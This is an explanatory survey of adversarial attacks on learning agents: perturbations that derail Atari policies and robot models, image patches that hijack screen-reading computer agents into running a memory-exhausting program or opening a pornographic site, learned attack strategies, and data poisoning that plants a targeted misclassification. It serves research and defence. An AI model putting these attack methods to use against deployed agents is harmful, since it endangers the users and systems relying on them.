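Differentiating the loss shows what the attack does to a DQN:

∇ₓJ = Σ_b p(b | x) · (∇ₓQ(x, b) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*)).

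Each term is the direction that closes the gap between the preferred action and one alternative, weighted by the softmax probability of that alternative. With only two actions, there is a single term, and its weight changes the length of the gradient but not the signs of its entries. The FGSM step therefore closes the gap fastest under the linear approximation. With more actions, the step is a compromise between closing several gaps.

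### How small changes reverse a choice

In a hypothetical example, an agent can move its paddle up or down, and its network estimates Q-values of 1.00 for up and 0.95 for down. The input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values, and the gradient of the gap between the two Q-values has an average magnitude of 0.002 per input value.

Changing every input value by ε = 0.001 in the right direction shifts the gap by 28,224 × 0.002 × 0.001, or about 0.056. This reverses a gap of 0.05, so the agent moves down. Random signs would typically shift the gap by only about 0.0003 if the gradient entries were equal in magnitude.

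A gap of 0.05 also means that the wrong move should lower the agent's return by only 0.05, as long as the agent plays well afterwards. An attacker who perturbs every frame prevents that. If the Q-values are exact for the optimal policy and there is no discounting, the expected loss over a game is the expected sum of the gaps at the steps where the agent chooses a worse action. A hundred mistakes, each with a gap of 0.05, would lower the return by 5 points.

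### The Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on the Atari 2600 games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies for each game with DQN, A3C and TRPO. A3C is an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel, and TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. All the policies had the same network architecture, so network design cannot explain differences between the algorithms.

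For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random initial weights and kept up to three that performed within 80% of the maximum score. In some cases, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified. Each result is the average undiscounted return over ten rollouts, or runs of the policy in the game.

Perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.001 reduced the return by half or more in many cases. The experiments also covered ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits. In one Pong example, the DQN policy chose a good move on the original frame, but the perturbation made it miss the ball and lose the point. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but the DQN policies were more susceptible, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

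The overall finding is better supported than the ranking of the algorithms. There were at most three policies per game and algorithm, so a few unusually fragile networks could affect the comparison. Huang and colleagues did not include random noise of the same size as a control, but the calculation above suggests that it would have far less effect than FGSM, so it is unlikely to explain drops this large.

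### Transfer between policies

Attacks transfer less predictably between policies than between image classifiers. Two classifiers can learn from the same fixed dataset, but an agent's training data depend on its own actions. Two agents that start with different random weights will encounter different states and might learn to rely on different features of the screen.

Huang and colleagues tested transfer at two levels of attacker knowledge. At the first, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training algorithm and settings, but not its initial weights, and computes perturbations on another policy trained in the same way. At the second, the attacker does not know the algorithm either and uses a policy trained with a different one. At both levels, the attacker is assumed to have access to the training environment, such as the game's simulator.

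The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than those computed on the victim itself, and perturbations computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. These still significantly lowered the return in most games, particularly at larger values of ε. The surrogate and the victim always shared an architecture, so the experiments did not test the attack against a network of unknown design.

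### Assumptions behind the attack

The loss treats the policy's preferred action as correct, which is reasonable only if the policy is good at its task. If the agent was about to make a mistake, pushing it towards another action might help it. This matters little for the Atari experiments, because Huang and colleagues attacked only their best policies, but the attack might not do the same damage to a half-trained agent.

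The attacker also needs to intercept every frame and alter it before it reaches the policy. At ε = 0.001, this requires access to the network's numerical input, because the change is too small to make through the screen. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in these experiments, so one level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The perturbation is about a quarter of that, and Huang and colleagues note that it disappears when the frame is converted to 8-bit form. They suggest that attackers might one day place perturbations on physical objects, such as paint on a road surface, but they did not test this.

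Finally, the loss does not measure how much harm a wrong action does. Moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm when the ball is at the far end of the court, but it can lose the point when the ball is close. FGSM attacks both frames with equal strength and does not target the most harmful action. An attacker who looks ahead can choose more carefully when to attack and which action to induce.

### Robots that follow written instructions

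More recent work applies bounded perturbations to much larger policies, such as vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the carrot", and output commands for a robot. Developers usually train them on recorded demonstrations, so the models have no Q-values to attack. Researchers measure an attack's effect by how often the robot completes its task.

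Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked three such models in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. OpenVLA-OFT maps its inputs directly to actions. DeepThinkVLA first writes a plan in words, and RD-VLA passes its internal representation through the same layers 12 times before it acts. Each condition consisted of 600 episodes, with 15 attempts at each of 40 tasks.

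The attack on DeepThinkVLA closely follows that of Huang and colleagues. The model divides each dimension of its action into 2,048 bins and predicts one bin per dimension, much as a classifier predicts a class. The attacker records the bins the model chooses for the clean image, then perturbs the image to raise the cross-entropy loss for those choices. The model's written plan stays fixed while the attacker computes the perturbation, but the model writes a new plan when it receives the perturbed image.

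The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed its task. PGD took ten steps.

| Model | Clean | FGSM, ε = 4/255 | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 4/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 35.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 75.5% | 49.8% |
| RD-VLA | 89.2% | 87.7% (transferred) | 65.2% (transferred) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

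The FGSM perturbations for RD-VLA came from DeepThinkVLA, so those two figures probably understate its vulnerability. All the other attacks used the attacked model's own gradients.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than six times the larger budget, left OpenVLA-OFT with a success rate of 89.0% and DeepThinkVLA with 92.7%, so their failures under PGD depend on the direction of the perturbation. RD-VLA fell to 14.8% with the same noise, so it is more generally fragile. The study cannot show that RD-VLA's repeated layers are responsible, because Trinh and colleagues tested only one model of each type and the three also differ in size and training data.

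All of these attacks took place in simulation. Trinh and colleagues warn that failure under PGD shows only that a model depends on small visual differences, and that the same perturbation might not work in the physical world. Timing is another obstacle, since an episode with PGD took about ten times as long as one without an attack. A simulation can pause while the attacker computes the next perturbation, but objects around a physical robot would keep moving.

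### Making a robot stop

When an attack makes a robot move wrongly, the movement can change what the camera sees and make the current perturbation useless. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, avoided this problem by making the robot stop, so that its view stays the same and the perturbed image can keep working. They also point out that an observer could mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task.

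Unlike Huang and colleagues' attack, this one targets a specific output: the attacker takes sign steps that raise the probability of a token that halts the robot. For OpenVLA this is a special "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA and π₀ it marks the end of an action sequence. The attacker has full access to the model but does not know what instruction the user will give, so the same image has to work for many instructions.

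FreezeVLA alternates between two steps to achieve this. It first replaces words in a set of 20 sample instructions with synonyms, keeping the changes that make the model less likely to freeze. It then updates the image against all 20 of these harder instructions at once. Wang and colleagues used 100 image steps with a budget of 4/255, then tested each image with the task's original instruction. The table gives the percentage of images that froze the model, averaged over four sets of LIBERO tasks:

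| Perturbation | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD with one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| PGD with 20 instructions written by a language model | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| FreezeVLA with the same kind of instructions | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary PGD came from using many varied instructions, and the synonym search added less. A perturbation computed for a single instruction often failed with another on the same image. This matters for any attacker who can alter the images a robot receives but not the instructions its user gives.

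The budget ε also had a large effect. On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked at 1/255 but succeeded more than 95% of the time on average at 8/255. These percentages are the share of images that freeze a model, so they are not comparable with those of Trinh and colleagues, which are the share of tasks that a robot fails to complete. Wang and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation, and they acknowledge that the attack requires access to the model's parameters.

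### Agents that read screens

Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and issuing mouse clicks, keystrokes or short programs. An attacker may not need to intercept such an agent's input, because if the agent visits a social media site, its screenshots will include images that strangers have uploaded.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested this kind of attack in Windows Agent Arena, an environment for evaluating such agents. They perturbed about one-seventh of the screen, either part of the desktop background or an image in a social media post. The perturbation had to make the agent's model output the exact text the attacker chose. One 33-token target was a program that would exhaust the computer's memory, and a 52-token target would open a pornographic website.

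The attack uses PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, but the path from the screen to the model complicates it. Pixel brightness levels must be whole numbers, so the attacker rounds the perturbed image after every step. The agent also shrinks each screenshot before passing it to the model, and the attacker replaces this resizing with a differentiable approximation. A separate program, the screen parser, draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements. The attacker cannot compute gradients through the parser, so Aichberger and colleagues placed the perturbation in an area without boxes and checked that it did not cause new ones to appear there.

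They first optimised each patch for a single user request and screenshot, with Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) as the agent's model. Every patch worked on the request and screenshot it was made for. Most also worked fairly often with other requests, but none worked when the rest of the screen changed.

They then optimised patches over combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps. These patches worked every time on new requests and screenshots when the model always chose its most likely next token, and between 75% and 90% of the time when it sampled. With a different screen parser, the success rate fell to between 40% and 98% without sampling, and between 24% and 71% with sampling.

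Aichberger and colleagues also tested whether a patch would still work in the middle of a task. The agent had to open a browser, find a social media site and summarise the latest posts, which took up to ten steps. They inserted the patches into the screenshots once the agent had reached the site, when the model's input also included a record of its earlier actions. On screens not used in the optimisation, the patches succeeded in 67% of cases for one target text and 42% for the other, without sampling.

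*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) includes a smaller demonstration in which the image was on the web page throughout. An agent controlling a browser in an isolated copy of a music site was told to open the first recommended playlist. It did so when the image was clean, but a version with an ℓ∞-bounded perturbation diverted it from the task. This single case study shows that the attack can work, but not how often it succeeds.

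These tests also used controlled environments, but they are closer to real use than tests on a simulated robot, because a screen-reading agent works entirely in software. Poor transfer between models is a more serious obstacle. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one patch jointly for three Llama models, and it succeeded at least 92% of the time on each. It largely failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, even though the instruction-tuned version was among the three. An attacker using this method therefore needs the weights of the model that the victim's agent runs on, which are available only for open-weight models.

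## Spreading an attack over a whole episode

A gradient sign step against one observation makes the agent less likely to take its preferred action, regardless of how much worse the alternative is. However, the attacker wants a low return over the whole episode, which is one complete run of the task. An attack can cause a mistake at every step and still do much less damage than the same budget allows.

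### An example with two costs

Suppose an agent in state A has three actions. The correct action ends the episode without losing any points, and a careless one ends it with a loss of 1 point. The third loses nothing immediately but leads to state B, where the agent loses 10 points. The perturbation budget is large enough to induce any of the three.

If an attacker compares only immediate rewards, it induces the careless action and the agent loses 1 point. Looking one step further ahead lets the attacker make the agent lose 10. The loss function that Huang and colleagues used on Atari games doesn't include rewards, so the result would depend on which alternative action the network's gradient pointed towards.

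If B always costs 10 points, accurate Q-values are enough to find the best attack. The problem is harder if the agent can still escape. Suppose that B also offers a choice between a correct action, which costs nothing, and a wrong one, which costs 10. An agent left alone would choose correctly, so the Q-value of entering B is 0. But the attacker can perturb the observation in B as well:

| Action in state A | Immediate reward | Q-value if the agent then acts freely | Return if the attack continues |
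|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Enter B | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The strongest attack therefore begins with an action that the agent's own Q-values rate as harmless.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used small environments of this kind to prove that common single-step attack methods can fail to find the strongest attack. In one environment, the agent's preferred first action leads to a state where the agent normally does well but an attacker can do unusual damage. The best attacker makes that action more likely, whereas an attack using Huang and colleagues' loss makes it less likely.

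### Choosing when to attack

Some researchers kept the single-frame attack and looked for the frames where it does the most harm. An attack on only a few frames may be easier to carry out and harder to notice. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack, so the attacker needs a simple rule for choosing one.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the critic of an A3C agent that played Pong to choose which frames to attack. They applied FGSM with ε = 0.001 only when the critic's estimate of the return from the clean frame exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which altered about 125. The evidence comes from one game and one algorithm, and the paper shows the returns only as graphs.

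Kos and Song also tested random noise as a control, which Huang and colleagues had not done. Uniform noise of up to 0.02, twenty times the FGSM budget, had little effect on the agent.

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) uses the opposite rule. Its attacker acts when the critic's estimate falls below a threshold, for example when a running robot is about to fall. Each rule suits its task, since a high estimate in Pong may indicate a chance to score that the agent can still lose, while a low estimate for the robot indicates a fall that a small perturbation can make certain. The critic estimates how well the agent is likely to do, not how much its next action matters.

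Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to measure the importance of the next action from the policy itself:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s), with both taken over the actions a.

The attacker perturbs the observation only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle and rises when the agent must move immediately to reach it. To compute c for a DQN, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax.

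The attack perturbs the agent's input to push it towards its least preferred action. It computes the perturbation with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen output, and stops once the largest change to any pixel is below 0.007. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the time steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

The rule assumes that a strong preference indicates a harmful mistake. In the two-cost example with an escape, a softmax of the Q-values gives c ≈ 0.27 in state A and c > 0.99 in state B. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker would wait for B, but the agent would never reach B unless it was attacked in A.

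A learned rule can produce a very different schedule. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train attackers against three agents, and all three attackers concentrated their perturbations in the first steps of an episode. They needed an average of only seven to nine perturbations to remove almost all of the 492 points the agents could lose. Lin and colleagues' rule depends on the policy's preferences and does not assume that attacks work best near the end of an episode, but the paper attributes that assumption to them and presents its results as evidence against it. If an agent earns reward until it fails, it loses the most by failing early, which may explain the learned schedule.

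### Luring an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also proposed the enchanting attack, which plans ahead. The attacker chooses a target state and trains a video prediction model to forecast the frame that a sequence of actions will produce. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target. It then draws new sequences that resemble those 400 and repeats the process.

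The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state. Replanning accounts for steps where the perturbation fails.

In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent close to the target more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the video predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets from random actions, so the success rate measures control over the agent rather than lost reward. An attacker could use this method to lead the agent to B in the two-cost example, but would have to know in advance that B was bad for the agent.

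### Following the critic's gradient

Q-values already include an estimate of later rewards, so an attacker can use them without a model of the environment. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, objected that making the best action less likely may only lead the agent to the second best. Their attack instead selects the action with the lowest Q-value, a_w, and lowers the loss

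J = −log π(a_w | x).

The attacker limits the perturbation in the ℓ2 norm, and so moves the observation along the gradient rather than its sign. The attacker tries several random step lengths and finds the action that each resulting observation would induce. A Q-network then estimates the value of each action in the true state, and the attacker keeps the observation whose action has the lowest value. For agents with continuous actions, the attacker follows the gradient of the critic's estimate through the actor network.

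Pattanaik and colleagues tested the attack on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It lowered rewards more than Huang and colleagues' attack, as did a version that tried random perturbations and used the Q-network to choose among them.

Random search probably succeeded because the observations are small, with only four numbers in the first task and two in the second. Correct signs have less advantage over random ones when there are fewer features. The advantage is a factor of about 55 for the small colour image in the earlier example, but only 2 for four features. These results are therefore weak evidence about agents that observe images.

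Sun and colleagues later compared both objectives on DQN agents in seven Atari games. In six of them, steering the agent toward its worst action did less damage than steering it away from its best one. A small budget may be enough to make the agent choose its second-best action but not its worst.

In their 2020 paper on observation attacks, Zhang and colleagues found an error in the critic-based method for continuous actions. Pattanaik and colleagues had chosen the altered observation x to lower Q(x, π(x)). This value can fall because x resembles a dangerous situation, even if the policy responds to x with a good action. The attack should instead lower Q(s, π(x)), the value of taking that action in the true state s. The corrected attack was more successful.

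PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, doesn't learn Q-values. Its critic estimates only V(s), the value of a state. An attack that lowers V(x) repeats the mistake of making the observation look bad without necessarily making the action bad. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) found that attacks that used V needed a budget of at least 0.2 to be effective on simulated robots, ten times the budget at which it measured the running time of its attacks.

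One reason to use V anyway is that it saves computation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes an FGSM-like attack on a PPO critic as a way to imitate a trained attacker with one backward pass. But the objection to lowering V(x) seems to apply here too.

Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that do not need the agent's critic. In Robust Sarsa, the attacker runs the fixed policy and trains a new Q-network on the resulting data. The network learns to match Q(s, a) to the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next state and action. A penalty discourages it from assigning very different values to nearly identical actions, because such jumps would make its gradient unreliable for the attack.

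The maximal action difference attack, or MAD, searches within the budget for the observation that most changes the policy's distribution over actions. It uses no estimate of value. FGSM from the clean observation fails because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues instead take several gradient steps with added noise.

Robust Sarsa tries to learn a Q-network for the fixed policy, but even a perfect one would not find the best attack in the two-cost example. It would estimate what happens if the attacker stops after one step, so it would rate entering B as harmless.

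### The attack as a decision problem

To account for later attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent and its environment, in which p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. An SA-MDP adds the set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent in state s. With an ℓ∞ budget, B(s) contains every observation x with ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ ε.

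For a fixed policy π, let W(s) be the lowest expected return that an attacker can force from state s. It satisfies

W(s) = min Σₐ π(a | x) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′)], with the minimum over x in B(s).

The altered observation x appears only in the policy, while the true state s determines the reward R and the next state. W(s′) is the value of the next state if the attack continues. In the two-cost example without discounting, W is −10 in state B. The attacker's options in A then yield 0, −1 and 0 + (−10), so W is −10 there as well, and the best attack begins by sending the agent to B.

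This equation has the same form as the one that defines an optimal policy in reinforcement learning, with a minimum in place of a maximum. The attacker can be treated as an agent that chooses x and receives the negative of the victim's reward. The victim is part of the attacker's environment, because a fixed policy always responds to the same observation with the same action probabilities. Finding the best attack is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Under standard conditions, there is an optimal attack that chooses each observation based only on the current state.

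*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this in a grid with a target worth 1 point and traps that each subtract 1 point. The agent had an optimal policy stored as an exact table, and it reached the target easily when it saw its true position. The attacker could shift the observed position by one cell. After solving the attacker's decision problem, the researchers could make the agent run into a trap repeatedly. The agent didn't use a neural network, so the weakness was in the policy itself.

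### Training a network to attack

When there are too many states to solve the equation exactly, an attacker can train a network to approximate the solution. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), an early example, trained a network to perturb a DQN's inputs so that the DQN's behaviour would earn a reward chosen by the attacker. A reward is more flexible than the target state in the enchanting attack because it can express many aims besides reaching a state.

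The learned adversary in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper is trained to lower the victim's return. Its network receives the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ. The attacker clips s + Δ to the ℓ∞ budget and shows the result to the victim. The victim acts, the environment returns a reward r, and the attacker stores −r as its own reward. After collecting a batch of these steps, the attacker updates its network with PPO.

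The method never differentiates through the victim, so the attacker does not need the victim's parameters. It does not use the gradient sign and keeps only the ℓ∞ limit. But the attacker needs many episodes of interaction with the victim and its rewards, and has to learn how perturbing each feature affects the victim's behaviour, which is difficult when the observation is an image.

### A learned director and a gradient step

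An Atari observation of four frames contains 28,224 numbers, but the agent chooses from at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation affects the return only by changing the agent's action probabilities. The attacker can therefore learn which change in behaviour would be harmful, then use the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that causes it.

Their method, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), uses a learned "director" and an "actor" that requires no training. (This actor is part of the attack and has nothing to do with the actor network in an actor-critic agent.) For a victim that always takes its most probable action, one step proceeds as follows:

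1. The director observes the true state s and chooses a target action â.
2. The actor looks for an observation x within the budget that makes π(â | x) exceed the probability of every other action by as much as possible. It computes the gradient of this margin and takes one FGSM step of size ε to raise it.
3. The victim acts on x, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The director records −r as its reward and uses it to update its policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

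In the two-cost example, the director could learn to choose "enter B" in state A and the wrong action in state B. The actor would handle each choice as a separate targeted attack.

If the victim samples its actions, the director outputs a direction, which is a list of changes to the action probabilities that sum to zero. The actor then tries to move the probabilities as far as possible in that direction. If the actions are continuous, such as forces on a robot's joints, the director chooses a target action, and the actor brings the policy's output as close to it as the budget allows.

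Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director, combined with an exact actor, produces the strongest attack within the budget. At least one of the strongest attacks pushes the policy as far as it can go in some direction, so the director only has to search over directions, not distances. The guarantee does not cover the implementation, since a single FGSM step only approximates the solution to the actor's problem and reinforcement learning may not find the best director.

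### Comparing the returns

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on DQN agents in Atari games, averaging the reward over 1,000 episodes. The table includes five of their seven games. "Best action" is Huang and colleagues' objective and "worst action" is Pattanaik and colleagues'.

| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best action | Worst action | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
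| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

PA-AD reduced the agent to the lowest possible score in Pong and RoadRunner. Its advantage was small in Seaquest, where a version of the best-action attack with momentum lowered the reward to 2,337, almost the same as under PA-AD. Momentum carries part of each gradient step over to the next.

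The learned adversary did little more than random noise. Sun and colleagues gave it the same number of training steps as PA-AD, so the comparison shows that it learns slowly from images, though it might still learn with more training. None of the budgets exceeds the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used, so these attacks also require access to the network's numerical input.

The results are closer on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. These agents observe a short list of positions and velocities instead of an image. The next table combines results from Sun and colleagues with those for the critic-based attack from the 2021 paper. All the agents used PPO, and each result is an average over 50 episodes.

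| Task | Features | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

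The critic-based attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, which supports the objections to relying on the agent's critic. Robust Sarsa did much more damage and nearly stopped the robots on HalfCheetah and Ant. Under the learned adversary, both robots moved in the wrong direction and earned negative rewards. The comparison somewhat favours Robust Sarsa and the learned adversary, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for each and reported the lowest reward.

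PA-AD was strongest on three of the four tasks, with its largest lead on Ant, where the observation has the most features. The learned adversary did better on HalfCheetah, so Sun and colleagues' claim that PA-AD universally outperforms earlier methods does not match their own results. PA-AD also needs the victim's gradients, while the learned adversary can treat the victim as a black box.

### Perturbations prepared in advance

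Even with a trained director, the attacker must compute a gradient at every step. If that takes too long, the agent will act before the perturbation is ready. Kos and Song reduced the work by recomputing the FGSM perturbation only every tenth frame and adding the same perturbation to the frames in between. This was as effective as recomputing it for every frame, probably because successive frames of Pong look very similar. Attacking every tenth frame and leaving the others clean was not very effective, so the attack had to perturb the frames in between too.

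An attacker can go further and compute a universal perturbation, one pattern intended to work on any observation. With recorded observations x₁, …, x_N and the actions a₁, …, a_N that the policy prefers for them, one version of the problem is

maximise Σᵢ J(θ, xᵢ + η, aᵢ) over η, subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε.

All the observations share the same pattern η. The attacker optimises it before the episode and then only has to add it to each observation.

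A single pattern gives the attacker little control over which mistake the agent makes. In CopyCAT, a method by Hussenot and colleagues that the 2024 survey describes, the attacker prepares a separate pattern for each target action, then chooses an action at each step and adds the matching pattern. In principle, a director like the one in PA-AD could choose the actions, and the attack would then need no gradients during the episode.

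*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations* measured how much time an attacker saves by preparing a perturbation in advance. Against a PPO agent on Walker2d, the attacker had about 0.0079 seconds to act at each step. The universal perturbation took 8.75 seconds to prepare and then 0.000029 seconds per step. FGSM took about ten times as long per step, 0.00031 seconds, but was still well within the limit. Another attack took about 0.02 seconds per step, which was too slow. Advance preparation is more useful against large policies or in place of attacks with many gradient steps, such as the PGD attacks that made episodes of a simulated robot arm about ten times longer.

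More recent work has tested universal perturbations on policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) attacked five types of these policies on three robot-arm tasks with a budget of 0.0625. The table compares their success rates under random noise with those under a universal perturbation computed on the same type of policy:

| Policy | Lift: noise / attack | Can: noise / attack | Square: noise / attack |
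|---|---|---|---|
| Standard behaviour cloning | 100% / 77% | 72% / 2% | 64% / 7% |
| LSTM-GMM | 41% / 23% | 83% / 48% | 41% / 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% / 83% | 2% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% / 97% | 99% / 0% | 96% / 12% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% / 100% | 93% / 30% | 68% / 10% |

The diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It was the most reliable policy under random noise on Can and Square, but one fixed pattern made it fail every time on Can. The same pattern reduced the success rate of standard behaviour cloning on Can to 1% and that of LSTM-GMM, which remembers earlier observations, to 11%, while VQ-BeT still succeeded half the time.

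The attacks had much less effect on Lift, which tolerates larger errors in the robot's movements. Implicit behaviour cloning already failed almost every time on Can and Square under random noise, so its low scores on those tasks can't be used to judge the attacks.

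## Steering what a model learns: chosen targets, data streams and learning agents

Error-maximising noise lowers overall accuracy, but the poisoner computes it on a trained model without working out how it will change the victim's training. Other attackers choose each perturbation for its effect on a parameter update, so they can aim for more specific results, such as an error on one chosen photograph, a sudden failure at a chosen moment, or an agent that learns to lose.

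### What one training step does for the attacker

Let A(θ) be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker can use A(θ) = J(θ, z, k) to make the model give the wrong label k to a chosen image z, or the negative of the loss on clean data to make the model fail in general.

The victim updates its parameters from θ to θ − βg, where β is the learning rate and g is the average gradient of the training loss over the current batch. The linear approximation behind FGSM works for a small change in the parameters as well as for a small change in the input:

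A(θ − βg) ≈ A(θ) − β ∇θA(θ) · g.

The attacker's loss falls when the product ∇θA(θ) · g is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. This is called gradient alignment. When it holds, training that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's.

The attacker can influence g through the training images. An image x with label y and perturbation η contributes ∇θJ(θ, x + η, y), so the attacker computes v = ∇θA(θ), holds it fixed, and looks for the η that makes v · ∇θJ(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible. With an ℓ∞ budget, a single sign step is

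η = ε · sign(∇ₓ[v · ∇θJ(θ, x, y)]).

This has the same form as FGSM but is meant to raise the alignment instead of the loss. Computing it takes a second round of backpropagation, through the calculation of the first gradient.

Logistic regression shows what such a step does to an image. Each example's gradient is its pixel values multiplied by −y and by c, the probability that the model gives to the other label. If the poisoned image x belongs to class k, the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of the target image z is x · z multiplied by both images' values of c. With c held fixed, the best perturbation is ε · sign(z), which adds a faint imprint of the target to x.

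Suppose the images have 3,072 features, which vary independently around the average image with a standard deviation of 0.25, and ε is 16/255. For two unrelated images, x · z is typically about 3.5 in size. The perturbation adds about 38 to it, while z · z is about 192. If c were the same for both, one perturbed image would therefore move the parameters about a fifth as far towards the attacker's goal as a mislabelled copy of the target would. In practice c is smaller for the perturbed image, because its label is correct and the model soon learns it, so the attacker needs more than five such images to match the effect of one mislabelled copy.

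An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy needs poisoned examples whose gradients oppose those of clean data. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) therefore predicts that these gradients will point in almost exactly the opposite direction to clean gradients and be much larger in magnitude.

### Misclassifying one chosen image

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used gradient alignment for targeted poisoning in *Witches' Brew*. Their example is a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to label one suitcase as safe, but can make only small changes to a few training images, which human reviewers then label correctly. The trained system performs normally in tests, and the error appears only when that suitcase arrives.

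If the attacker could add the suitcase to the training data with the label "safe", the victim would learn the error directly. Geiping and colleagues instead perturb correctly labelled images so that they produce a similar gradient. They do not try to match its length, because gradient lengths vary dramatically during training. They match only its direction, by minimising

B(η) = 1 − cos(∇θJ(θ*, z, k), Σᵢ ∇θJ(θ*, xᵢ + ηᵢ, k)).

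Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and θ* again stands for the parameters of a fixed network trained on clean data. B is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The procedure is:

1. Choose a small number of training images from class k and give each a random perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget.
2. Shift and crop each image at random, sometimes flip it, and compute the gradient of B with respect to the perturbations.
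3. Update the perturbations with signed Adam, then project them back into the budget. (Adam is a common optimiser that smooths gradients over several steps, and the signed version keeps only the sign of each change.)
4. Repeat the second and third steps 250 times.
5. Run the whole search from eight random starts and keep the perturbations with the lowest B.

The random shifts and crops imitate data augmentation, the random changes that victims commonly make to images during training. The attack on CIFAR-10 always succeeded when neither side used augmentation. Its success rate fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and rose to 91.25% when the attacker used it too.

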